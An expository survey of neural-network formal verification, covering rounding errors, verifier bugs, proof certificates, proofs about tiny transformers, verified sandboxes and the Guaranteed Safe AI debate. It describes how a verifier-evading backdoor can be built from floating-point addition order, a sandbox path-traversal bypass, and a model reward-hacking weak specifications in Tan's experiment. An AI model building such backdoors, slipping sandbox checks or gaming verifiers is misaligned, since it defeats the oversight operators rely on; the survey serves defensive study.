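The network's output y is 0 almost everywhere, but it rises to 1 at x = 0.5005 and falls back to 0 at x = 0.501. Suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 0.5. A random test refutes it about once in 2,000 tries. A gradient search does only about twice as well, because the gradient is zero at 999 in 1,000 random starting points and the search can't move from there. The three ReLUs switch at three points, which divide the function into four straight pieces. Each piece is highest at one of its ends, so a verifier can check the ends and find y = 1 at x = 0.5005. Trained networks probably contain few spikes this sharp, which may be why gradient attacks usually perform well, but a developer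 who relies on an attack alone has to assume that there are none.

Writing the specification also helps find unsafe cases. Before anyone can attempt a proof, they have to state exactly what the system should do, and this alone can expose contradictions. The SPIR-V group used a tool to check every example up to a certain size, rather than proving the rules correct for programs of every size, on the theory that most mistakes show up in small examples. The problems they found did appear in small examples, and much larger ones revealed no more. A team without the time for a full proof could get much of the benefit this way.

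### Counterexamples that may never occur

A proof must hold for every input in the chosen region, however unlikely, so it may fail because of an input that no one will ever encounter. For example, Property 2 of ACAS Xu applies when the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, which is faster than sound at sea level, and the intruder at 60 feet per second or less (about 36 knots), too slow for most aeroplanes to stay in the air. The 35 counterexamples all lie in this region, so they would have been a weak reason to ground a drone even if the networks' advice there had been plainly wrong.

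The remedy is to narrow the region to the inputs that matter and try the proof again. Each exclusion needs a justification, because it is easy to dismiss an inconvenient counterexample as unrealistic. Physical limits on an aircraft's speed or turning can justify excluding some inputs. But if an attacker might target an image classifier, an input can't be excluded just because it is rare in ordinary use, since the attacker could construct it.

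Published successes also give a biased picture. A failed proof that reveals a crash in Java's sorting routine is easier to publish than months of proof work that find no errors. The examples therefore show that proof attempts can find failures that testing missed, but not how often they do. The verification competition avoids part of this bias by reporting the result of every problem. However, at least 35 of its 47 ACAS Xu refutations are ones that Katz and colleagues had already found for property 2, which covers a supersonic drone meeting an aircraft flying almost too slowly to stay airborne.

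## Checking that a proof can be believed

A verifier can return a misleading "proved" result. Its arithmetic may differ from the deployed network's, it may have a bug, or the property it checked may not express what people wanted. A reviewer needs a separate check for each fault.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers reason about a network that computes exactly, with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 2²⁴ + 2, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

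2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1

Rounding errors are usually far smaller than this and change a classifier's answer only when two labels have almost the same score. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) created such near-ties on purpose. It used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and two image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their input.

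Jia and Rinard started with an image for which MIPVerify had proved that no allowed change alters the label, and darkened it until the proof was about to fail. The verifier still returned "proved" for the darkened image, but some allowed change now brought a wrong label's score almost level with the right one's. They used the verifier to find that change. They then added random noise of at most 0.0000002 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept any noise that moved the running network closer to an error.

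They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the network and produced a wrong label in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method of computing convolutions, known for its larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the other four methods failed in 50 of 256. Each of the 82 inputs is a counterexample to a property that a complete verifier had "proved". An ordinary photograph would rarely be so close to a tie between labels, but an attacker can choose a brightness that produces a near-tie.

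CROWN, the incomplete verifier inside α,β-CROWN, did better on the digit images. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 originals and for none of the darkened ones, because its loose bounds left a margin wider than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that leaving such a margin on purpose, for example by proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999, guarantees nothing. They built a network in which one decisive unit is just barely off for every allowed input, so rounding can switch it on. CROWN "proved" the network robust, but they found failing inputs for all five ways of running it. A margin works only if someone has also limited how much the network can magnify a rounding error.

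### Networks that change when deployed

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A *theoretically sound* verifier gives correct bounds on what the network would compute with exact numbers. A *practically sound* one gives correct bounds on what the deployed network actually computes. Some verifiers round their bounds outwards, but this achieves only theoretical soundness, because the deployed network may add the same numbers in a different order and produce a result outside those bounds.

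The order in which a network adds numbers depends on the software library, the processor and how many inputs the network handles at once, and it can vary from run to run. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, so a verifier can't try every order for a large network. Szász and colleagues suspect that even finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard.

They used this weakness to build a backdoor. They added a unit to a classifier of handwritten digits that computes a sum like the one above, and made the network change its answers when the sum came out differently. The classifier was right on 98.11% of test images in one setting and 0.11% in another. One version, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, worked properly on batches of ten images and failed when given one image at a time.

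Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed a backdoor triggered by a switch between 64-bit and 32-bit numbers, as well as the hardest of the three backdoors that depend on the order of addition. None of the eight environments they tried triggered the hardest one, although some possible orders of addition would.

An attacker has to build such a network deliberately, and these experiments don't suggest that ordinary training produces one. The danger is greatest for a buyer who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because a verifier approved it. One defence is to fix the hardware, software and batch size so that the order of operations never varies, and to make the verifier follow the same order and rounding. Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation is then practically sound.

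Another defence is to restrict the network's numbers to a coarse grid. If every exact sum is a multiple of 0.001 and the rounding error is always below 0.0005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach but note that researchers had studied such networks much less than ordinary ones.

### When contradictory answers both count

Rounding also complicates checking a counterexample, which should be easy. The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 1 for x from −1 to 1. Suppose one tool proves that y never exceeds 1.00005 on this range, and another returns x = 1.0001 as a counterexample. That input is slightly out of range, but a judge who allows errors of up to 0.0001 would accept it, and it does give a y above 1.00005. Both tools are then judged correct, because the tolerance gives the second tool a slightly wider input range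 than the one in the original question.

Earlier rounds of the yearly verification competition used such a tolerance, but Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 an input had to satisfy the original limits exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and checked the output against the original property. If the output violated the property exactly, the violation counted as correct, and a tool that had answered "proved" could lose 150 points, compared with the 10 points earned for a correct answer.

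To allow for small rounding differences, the tool still received full points if the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, but the result didn't count against tools that had answered "proved". In the example, x = 1 gives y = 1, which is 0.00005 short of a violation, so both tools would still score.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so the rule makes borderline verdicts repeatable without showing what exact arithmetic would give. A reviewer assessing a particular product should run the counterexample on that product's software and hardware.

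### Testing the verifier

If no tool in the competition finds a counterexample, an incorrect report that a property has been proved can go unnoticed. This happened in 2023, when Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported proofs of every property in a set about vision transformers. The organisers later traced these results to a problem with an external solver.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test problems with known answers to catch such errors. For each problem, they generated a random input with a label and chose a second input near the edge of the allowed region around it. They then trained a network to mislabel the second input while resisting attacks everywhere else in the region, two goals that conflict. The network had to mislabel the input by only a small margin, so that nearby scores wouldn't lead a search to it. Training against only the latest attack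 failed to hide any counterexamples, because each round undid earlier ones, so they trained against up to 300 recent attacks at once.

After training, they searched each region with much stronger attacks and discarded any problem whose counterexample the attacks found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. They also included 260 problems without a planted counterexample, so that a developer couldn't pass by always answering "not proved".

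In one group of networks, α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, both reported false properties as proved. These networks use average pooling, which slides a small window across an image and keeps the average inside it. Both verifiers used a library, auto_LiRPA, that was written as if the window always moved by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code.

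The 2023 version of Marabou also made false claims on 19 of the 20 hidden counterexamples in vision transformers and on all ten in a network with a curved activation function. Its developers suspect the link to an external solver, but the cause remains unknown. No verifier made a false claim about the 16 plain ReLU networks, which contain 137 of the counterexamples. The errors were in the verifiers' support for less common layers and functions, so a reviewer should check that the verifier's tests cover every kind of layer in the network.

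Passing this benchmark is only weak evidence that a verifier is correct. In another experiment, Zhou, Shen and colleagues made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT randomly discard some of the new subproblems they created at each step. On the four networks tested, the tools produced no false proofs until they discarded at least 38% of these subproblems.

Another simple check is to run the network on random inputs and see whether every internal value stays within the verifier's computed bounds. If a value falls outside its bounds by more than rounding error, there is a bug, even if the final property holds. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool, ACT, that does this. This check could catch an error like the one in auto_LiRPA without anyone having to find a counterexample to the property.

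Researchers have also found bugs in verifiers for ordinary software and hardware by generating random problems with known answers. Donaldson describes Equifuzz, which his group used on commercial tools that compare a chip design with a program. Equifuzz generates complicated programs that are certain to give the same result as a trivial design. If a tool reports that the two differ, its counterexample often gives a wrong value for the program's output. The researchers then use the tool to try to prove that the program produces that value. Several tools succeeded, which showed that they could prove false statements as well as fail to prove true ones.

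Donaldson himself isn't fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice. A bug misleads a user only if it affects a property that is false. But when a tool wrongly reports such a property as "proved", the user has no reason to keep looking for errors.

### Certificates that a smaller program can check

A reviewer can also have the verifier output evidence for its result. The evidence for "violated" is the counterexample, and the evidence for "proved" can be a *proof certificate*, a record of the argument that a much simpler program can check.

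For the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a certificate that y never reaches 1.1 can use the familiar split by the sign of x. When x is zero or positive, y equals x, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

x ≤ 1, y − x ≤ 0, −y ≤ −1.1

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −0.1. A counterexample would therefore require 0 ≤ −0.1, which is false. The same argument works for negative x, with −x in place of x.

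In general, a certificate gives each inequality a multiplier of zero or more. Here the multipliers are all 1. Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the inequalities contradict one another. Once the verifier has found them, the checker only has to multiply, add, confirm the contradiction, and make sure that the cases cover every input. It can do the arithmetic with exact fractions, and *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one case grows only in proportion to the size of the inequalities and multipliers.

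*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a system for checking the proofs produced by Marabou, a neural-network verifier. If a rounding error has made Marabou wrongly report "proved", the check fails on one of the proof's cases and the user gets a warning.

The main difficulty is the number of cases. A certificate with a million cases and a thousand 8-byte multipliers for each would take up 8 gigabytes. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that producing a certificate also slows the verifier, because it uses more memory and forces users to turn off optimisations that the certificate format doesn't support. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reduces certificate size by removing unneeded facts that the verifier derived. The best method in the paper made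 certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

The checker can have bugs too, although *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that it is much more practical to prove a small checker correct than a large verifier. Marabou's original checker was an ordinary C++ program that used floating-point numbers. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including its use of Farkas's lemma. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an earlier version that used exact arithmetic and let users accept parts of a proof unchecked to save time. A reviewer therefore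 needs to know whether the whole proof was checked.

*PICID* (2025) reports that only one checker for network proofs had itself been formally verified, and that this checker could handle only small networks because it did not support basic optimisations. PICID instead translates certificates into Alethe, a standard format that existing checkers can read, so that a reviewer can use a checker written by someone else.

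A certificate for exact arithmetic doesn't solve the rounding problem, and it may describe a different network from the deployed one if someone made a mistake converting the file. *TorchLean* (2026) avoids the conversion by using one definition of the network both to run it and to state the theorem. An outside solver can produce the certificate, and the proof assistant Lean checks it against that definition.

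### When the proved statement is the wrong one

Donaldson warns that a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification. He considers careful review and testing of specifications more important than ever now that AI systems write proofs.

A weak specification often looks sensible. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the sorting specification "The output list is in ascending order". Similarly, a network that always advises "strong left" satisfies property 3 of ACAS Xu, which rules out only "clear of conflict". A reviewer can look for such gaps by imagining a useless or dangerous system and checking whether it would meet the specification.

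The input region can also be too small. Property 3 covers intruders whose heading relative to the aircraft's is at least 3.10 radians. Headings in ACAS Xu run from −π to π, and both ends mean the opposite direction. Intruders at 3.12 and −3.12 radians are both flying almost straight at the aircraft, but the property covers only the first. A proof of property 3 therefore leaves out about half of the head-on courses that its informal description seems to include. A reviewer could find this gap by collecting encounters that engineers consider head-on and counting how many lie inside the region.

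A region may be empty, for example because someone entered one limit in feet and another in metres. Every property is true of an empty region, since it contains no counterexamples, so the verifier will correctly report "proved". Finding one input in the region before starting the proof rules this out.

Finally, a proof may depend on false assumptions about the system's surroundings. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues studied three systems in which several computers work together, all with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None of the bugs were in the protocols, the rules the computers follow to stay consistent, even though these are notoriously hard to get right.

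Most of the bugs came from the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on assumptions such as how the network delivers messages or what remains on a disk after a crash. Others were in the specifications or the tools that ran the proofs. The proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered, which suggests concentrating tests on the boundary.

In late 2025, testing exposed a similar problem in libcrux, a cryptographic library with many formally verified parts. The engineer Filippo Valsorda found that the library gave wrong results on some ARM processors. The error was in a small unverified function that replaced a processor instruction on chips without it, and the verified code depended on that function.

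### Which faults random tests would catch

Random tests of the deployed system don't depend on the verifier's arithmetic, code or model of the surroundings, so they can reveal some faults that undermine a proof, if those faults cause failures often enough.

| What is wrong with "proved" | Check | Would random tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding changes the answer near a tie | Verify the deployed arithmetic, or restrict numbers to a grid | Almost never |
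| A backdoor depends on hardware or batch size | Fix the environment and verify for it | Yes, if the tests trigger it |
| The verifier has a bug | Use problems with known answers, or check a certificate | Only if the network itself fails often |
| The property is too weak | Look for bad systems that satisfy it | Yes, if the tester judges by the original aim |
| The region leaves out real inputs | Count how many real inputs it contains | Yes, if failures there are common |
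| An assumption about the surroundings is false | List the assumptions and break each one deliberately | Only if it fails during the tests |

The digit classifier with the backdoor got almost every image wrong once triggered, so a handful of tests in the final environment would expose it. Running the same tests in batches of ten might miss it if the product processes one image at a time. Property 3 leaves out about half of head-on encounters. If the network wrongly advised "clear" in one in ten of the omitted encounters, it would fail in about 5% of all head-on encounters, and testing 60 random head-on encounters would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem.

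The hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench are much harder to find at random. In one network with 25 inputs, each input could vary by 0.5 in either direction, and the counterexamples lay on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly labelled point. A cube extending 0.00026 in each direction from a counterexample fills about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed region. The failing area may be larger than the cube, but the strongest attacks missed it, so random tests have almost no chance of finding it.

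The tester also needs to judge results independently of the formula in the proof. If a program checks each test of property 3 only against that formula, a network that always advises "strong left" will pass every one. Some assumptions hold throughout ordinary tests because the events that break them are rare. A computer network in a laboratory may never deliver the same message twice, so the tester has to send a duplicate on purpose to see what happens.

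## What can be proved about language models and the software around them

Nobody appears to have proved a useful safety property of a full-size language model. Existing proofs concern either tiny transformers or the ordinary software that runs a model and limits what it can do.

### Why the methods for small networks stall

Much of the difficulty comes from attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model scores every token up to that point by multiplying numbers computed from the two tokens. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average other numbers computed from the scored tokens. A verifier therefore must bound products of uncertain quantities twice in every layer. Splitting into cases can remove all the error from a ReLU, but not from a product.

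With only two tokens, the first one's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the amount by which its score exceeds the other's. If s is 3, the weight is 95%. But if the verifier can only bound s between −5 and 5, the weight could be anything from 0.7% to 99.3%, and the weighted average of the two tokens' values could fall almost anywhere between them. The next layer starts from that wide range. If each layer widened the ranges by an unnecessary 50%, they would be about 4 × 10¹⁷ times too wide after 100 layers.

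Developers could train a model so that a small change in its input can cause only a limited change in its output. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that this approach doesn't suit language models. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a far too pessimistic estimate of how much the output can change. The limits also stop attention from concentrating sharply on one token, which many tasks need.

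Text causes a further problem because prompts are separate points with no meaningful values in between, so a verifier can't enclose them in a box as it can all slightly altered versions of a photograph. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, run it on every prompt in the set. Avoiding this requires a short formal description of the set, such as "this question followed by any number of spaces", and a way to reason about that description. Even then, the verifier needs a formula for the forbidden outputs, which exists for "contains a word on this list" but not for "harmful".

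### A proof built on an explanation

The best small example of a proof about a transformer relies on understanding how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention layer and none of the other layers found in a full language model. On average, the networks answer correctly on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

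Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained network's weights carry out its task. Gross and colleagues found that networks trained to output the largest of four numbers attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. In the list 39, 39, 40, 39, the 40 receives 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention, so the network outputs 40. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one list in 7,000.

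They proved a lower limit on accuracy when all lists are equally likely. Their proofs have two parts. The first is a program that computes a number from the weights of any network of this design. The second is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed lower limit on its accuracy.

The simplest such program is brute force, which runs the network on every list. It gives the exact accuracy but needs about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

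A shorter proof considers at most three different numbers at a time: the largest, the last and one other. Whether a wrong answer beats the right one depends on a sum with one term for each number in the list. In the list 10, 25, 40, 12, for example, if the 10 adds more to the wrong answer's total than the 25 does, replacing the 25 with another 10 makes the task harder for the network. A network that gets the harder lists right must therefore get the original right. The order of the numbers has only a small effect, so the program assumes the worst order instead of trying them all. This leaves at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of three numbers, with a few cases for each.

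The shortest proofs involve only two numbers at a time. They treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and use the worst case in that group. They also take the worst value of each part of the calculation separately, which can make the bound much less accurate. Suppose one part contributes −y and another contributes y + z, where y runs from 0 to 10 and z from −0.1 to 0.1. The separate minimums, −10 and −0.1, add up to −10.1, but the true minimum of the sum is −0.1. The "mean+diff trick" of Gross and colleagues reduces this error by moving the second part's average over z, which is y, into the first part. This makes the first part always 0 and leaves z in the second, so the bound is exactly −0.1.

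| Proof | Growth of the work with vocabulary size v | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v⁵ | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | v³ | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | v² | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the trick | v² | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The last two proofs use about one operation for every eight input lists. This is possible only because they rely on facts about the mechanism that hold for many lists at once. Brute force treats the network as a table of about a billion unexplained numbers, while the proof that takes three numbers at a time leaves only about 16,000 unexplained.

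For this network, random testing would give a tighter figure. In 3,000 random lists, a tester would expect two or three failures and could then claim an accuracy of about 99.7% with 95% confidence. The proved figure of 95.3% is certain, but it allows the network to be wrong on almost 790,000 lists and doesn't show which ones. The experiment is useful because it shows how a proof can take less computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000, v³ is 10¹⁵ but v² is 10¹⁰.

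### Testing explanations, and errors that pile up

Such a proof also tests the explanation it is based on. Some of the shorter proofs replace the full table of attention scores with one simple pattern, "larger numbers get more attention". Gross and colleagues found that these proofs gave stronger guarantees for networks that fit the pattern closely, even when the amount of computation was the same. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to judge any explanation of a network's mechanism, since a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short calculation.

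*Evaluating Explanations* also cites two later studies that use the method, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025). It adds that a proof generally gives a useful guarantee only if the explanation describes what inside the network causes its output.

An explanation always leaves something out, and a proof based on it must allow for the largest error the omission could cause. In the original experiment, the table of attention scores is a product of several smaller tables. Simplifying the product causes little error. Simplifying the smaller tables first would save more work, but the proof would then have to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, which would make the guarantee useless.

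If 1,000 independent errors are each +1 or −1, their total is typically about 32 in size, but a proof that uses only the size of each error must allow for a worst case of 1,000. Three such stages in a row multiply a typical error by about 32,000 and a worst-case error by a billion. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and they call this a key obstacle to larger proofs. They suggest estimating the typical error instead. That might scale further, but the result would no longer be a proof, because it would assume independence, as some of the estimates of rare outputs do.

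They also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and their networks lack the other layers of a full transformer. The experiment gives no reason to think that anyone could soon do the same for a model with billions of weights, because no one can explain most of such a model's behaviour.

### Translating transformers into automata

Another approach replaces the transformer with a simpler machine called a *weighted automaton*. It has a fixed number of states, and each token moves it between states with a certain weight. To find the weight of a text, one multiplies the weights along each possible path and adds the products. Computer scientists have long had methods for comparing such machines and proving properties of them.

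Agarwal and colleagues propose a two-step translation. The first step rewrites attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time and keeps a running average. If the first two tokens have weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 20, their average is 17.5. A third token with weight 4 and value 5 makes up half the new total weight of 8, so the average becomes 11.25, the same as averaging all three at once. The paper's final formula divides by the total weight again, which would be wrong, but the construction works without that division. The weights depend on the last token, so the calculation has to start again for each new position in the text.

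The second step builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, each up to a chosen length. Each entry is the model's output for that beginning followed by that ending. A small automaton can reproduce the table if a few patterns account for all of it. If they account for it only approximately, the automaton's error depends on what they leave out.

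With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table has about 10¹⁰ rows and 10¹⁰ columns, or 10²⁰ entries. Filling it means running the model on every text of up to four tokens. The resulting guarantee covers texts of up to two tokens, which a tester could check directly with far less work.

The paper also describes a statistical test of whether a model's outputs come from nearly the same distribution as a known automaton's. The test needs only samples, so it would work on a model whose weights are secret, but it gives a confidence level instead of a proof. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the text.

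Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these demands kept them from implementing or evaluating the method on real transformers. So far, the translation is a mathematical argument about a transformer with one attention layer.

### Proving the software around a model

A language model acts on the world through ordinary programs. Serving code runs the model and returns each answer to the right user. A sandbox restricts which files and connections an AI agent can use, and a permission check allows or blocks each action the agent requests.

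Requirements for the software around a language model can often be written as formulas, such as "no request ever changes a file outside the folder /work". A careless check might accept every file name that starts with "/work/", including "/work/../secrets", which is outside the folder because the two dots mean "go up one folder". An attempt to prove the requirement would fail on that case. Once the check is correct, the proof covers every possible request, however the model produced it.

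The main obstacle has been the amount of work proofs take. According to Donaldson, the complete proof development for the 8,700 lines of C in the operating-system kernel seL4 comes to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for each line of C. The original proof took about 20 person-years (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*). That is roughly two lines of C per person per working day.

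CompCert, a verified compiler for C, took less work by this measure, with about 32,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of compiler. The ratio of proof to code may be higher for more ambitious projects. Donaldson cites a study that found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves.

Changing the software requires more proof work. After the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verification would fail because real programs never stop changing and a modified program may be as hard to verify as the original.

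Tools that prove more of the steps automatically can be fragile. Donaldson reports that at Amazon Web Services, small and seemingly unrelated edits can make previously verified code fail verification. As one verified permission system grew, the problem worsened until it delayed releases. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes how Amazon combines proof and testing for Cedar, a language for writing permission rules. Amazon wrote a specification of Cedar in Lean and tests the production code against it.

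### Proofs written by AI

Language models can now do much of this work. They do not have to be reliable, because the proof assistant rejects any wrong proof and the model can try again. Donaldson says that the best models of late 2025 were a sudden, large improvement, and that one of them helped him complete a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before.

Zhang and colleagues tested a small model on seL4 itself. They trained it on about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with an explanation, and left out the proofs of the theorems they planned to test it on. The model then proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, though that was on a different set of 340 theorems.

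Proving half the theorems is probably much less than half the work, because the model received the definitions and earlier results that each proof needed, and finding these is a large part of an expert's job. The model was also trained on the rest of the same project. But it proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three other security-related projects, and it is small enough for a company to run on its own machines.

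Larger models do better on short problems. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a set of 423 specifications in Lean and had it write a program and a proof for each. It solved 95% of them with up to 50 model calls per problem. Yao concludes that the field needs harder problems drawn from modern code.

Tan built such a set from a real cryptographic library and reports weak preliminary results on it. The difference suggests that models can now prove many small pieces of code correct but still struggle when a proof depends on hundreds of definitions spread across a project.

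Tan also found that a model can learn to exploit weak specifications. When he trained a model by rewarding it each time a verifier accepted its program, its score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But many of the accepted programs met the specification without solving the problem, just as a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be sorted. After Tan removed the weak specifications and let the model revise its attempts, its score on the cleaned-up problems rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

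AI could also keep proofs up to date as programs change, which would weaken the argument of DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis. Donaldson is less hopeful about fully automatic methods that explore every state of a system, since even a capable model can't reduce the number of states. Finding a proof is also hard in the worst case, but he suspects that writing one is more like programming than like solving the hardest logic puzzles.

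His own project, Keystone, applies AI-written proofs to the code that serves language models. It is a collaboration between Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency. Serving code has an unusually clear specification, because a known formula gives the scores for the next token from the model's weights and the preceding tokens. The proofs are difficult because fast servers don't follow the formula step by step. They reuse earlier work when prompts begin with the same text, and they process several users' prompts together. Keystone aims to prove that these shortcuts don't change the results.

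Security is another goal of the project, since a fault could leak one user's data to another or let an attacker shut the service down. The project began only recently, and its developers will have to decide how much rounding error to allow, because the last digits of the results can depend on how many prompts the server processes together.

### What such a proof leaves open about the model

If Keystone succeeds completely, it would prove that the server computes the function defined by the weights. That theorem would still be true if the weights made the model write malicious code and the server delivered exactly that code.

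A proof about a sandbox or a permission check is more useful for safety because it establishes a limit on what the model can do. The theorem is that the system carries out only permitted actions. It doesn't restrict which of them the model chooses, or in what order, so it guarantees safety only if every sequence of permitted actions is safe. For example, a permission check might allow an agent to email only three colleagues, but the agent could still deceive them.

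Even a perfectly verified sandbox would not have prevented the attack in the AISI incident of July 2026, because the testers had deliberately allowed open internet access. Removing that access would have stopped the attack, but also any legitimate work that needed it.

A specification that forbids all damage to other systems is much harder to write than one that protects the sandbox. One commenter in an online debate about formal verification gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a remote database and accidentally triggers an unknown bug. Ruling this out would require a description of every system the program might contact, including any undiscovered faults.

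### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Some researchers want to extend proof from software to its effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper argues that developers should have to provide evidence this strong for systems above certain levels of risk or capability.

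For example, an AI system might plan electricity flows through a power line that can carry 100 megawatts. The world model allows local demand between 60 and 80 megawatts, and the AI's plan adds 15 for charging batteries. The load can then be at most 95, so the verifier can prove that the plan respects the limit without examining how the AI arrived at it. But the world model can be wrong even when the proof is correct. If demand reaches 90 on an unusually cold evening, the line will carry 105 megawatts and overload.

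### Dickson's objections and the replies

The main written criticism is Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, and no one has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If both figures are right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

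The threats that most concern people are much harder to model than a landing. One example in the debate is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Dickson argues that such a proof would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start the simulation would also be missing. Mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes at the same rate.

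He doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles in time. It may be good at writing proofs, but he sees little sign that it will soon supply the models and the measurements. He also doubts that outsiders could use the proofs. Someone given a proof about a DNA machine can't easily confirm that it describes the machine in front of them, and a chatbot's users can't see what is running on the server.

Steve Omohundro, who has also argued for provably safe systems, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but said that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He focuses on protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware against AI attacks. An untrusted AI could also submit a design with a proof, and a small trusted program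 would check the proof before anyone used the design.

Another commenter objected that Dickson had replaced a modest claim with an impossible one. A DNA machine that provably refuses to make certain known pathogens needs a list of them and a reliable comparison, not a simulated human body. The commenter is right, and such a machine would be worth having, but its proof wouldn't cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

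Dickson had also written that supporters expect guarantees of zero failures. Martinez Suñe answered that the specification may contain probabilities, so the goal is to prove a limit on the chance of harm. For the power line, the limit could be an overload in at most one hour in 100,000. The proof would then depend on the world model's probabilities, which are as hard to justify as the input distribution D in a random test.

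*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by some of the people behind the proposal, gave a longer answer. Much of the argument that followed was about deliberately overcautious world models. A model that allows demand anywhere from 0 to 200 megawatts almost certainly includes the true demand, but no plan for a 100-megawatt line can pass under it. One critic, commenting on the response, called it "risible" to claim that a model could be both safely cautious and precise enough to be useful. Another asked how anyone would make such a model of human psychology, which would be needed to prove that an AI won't manipulate people. That question seems to have no good answer at present.

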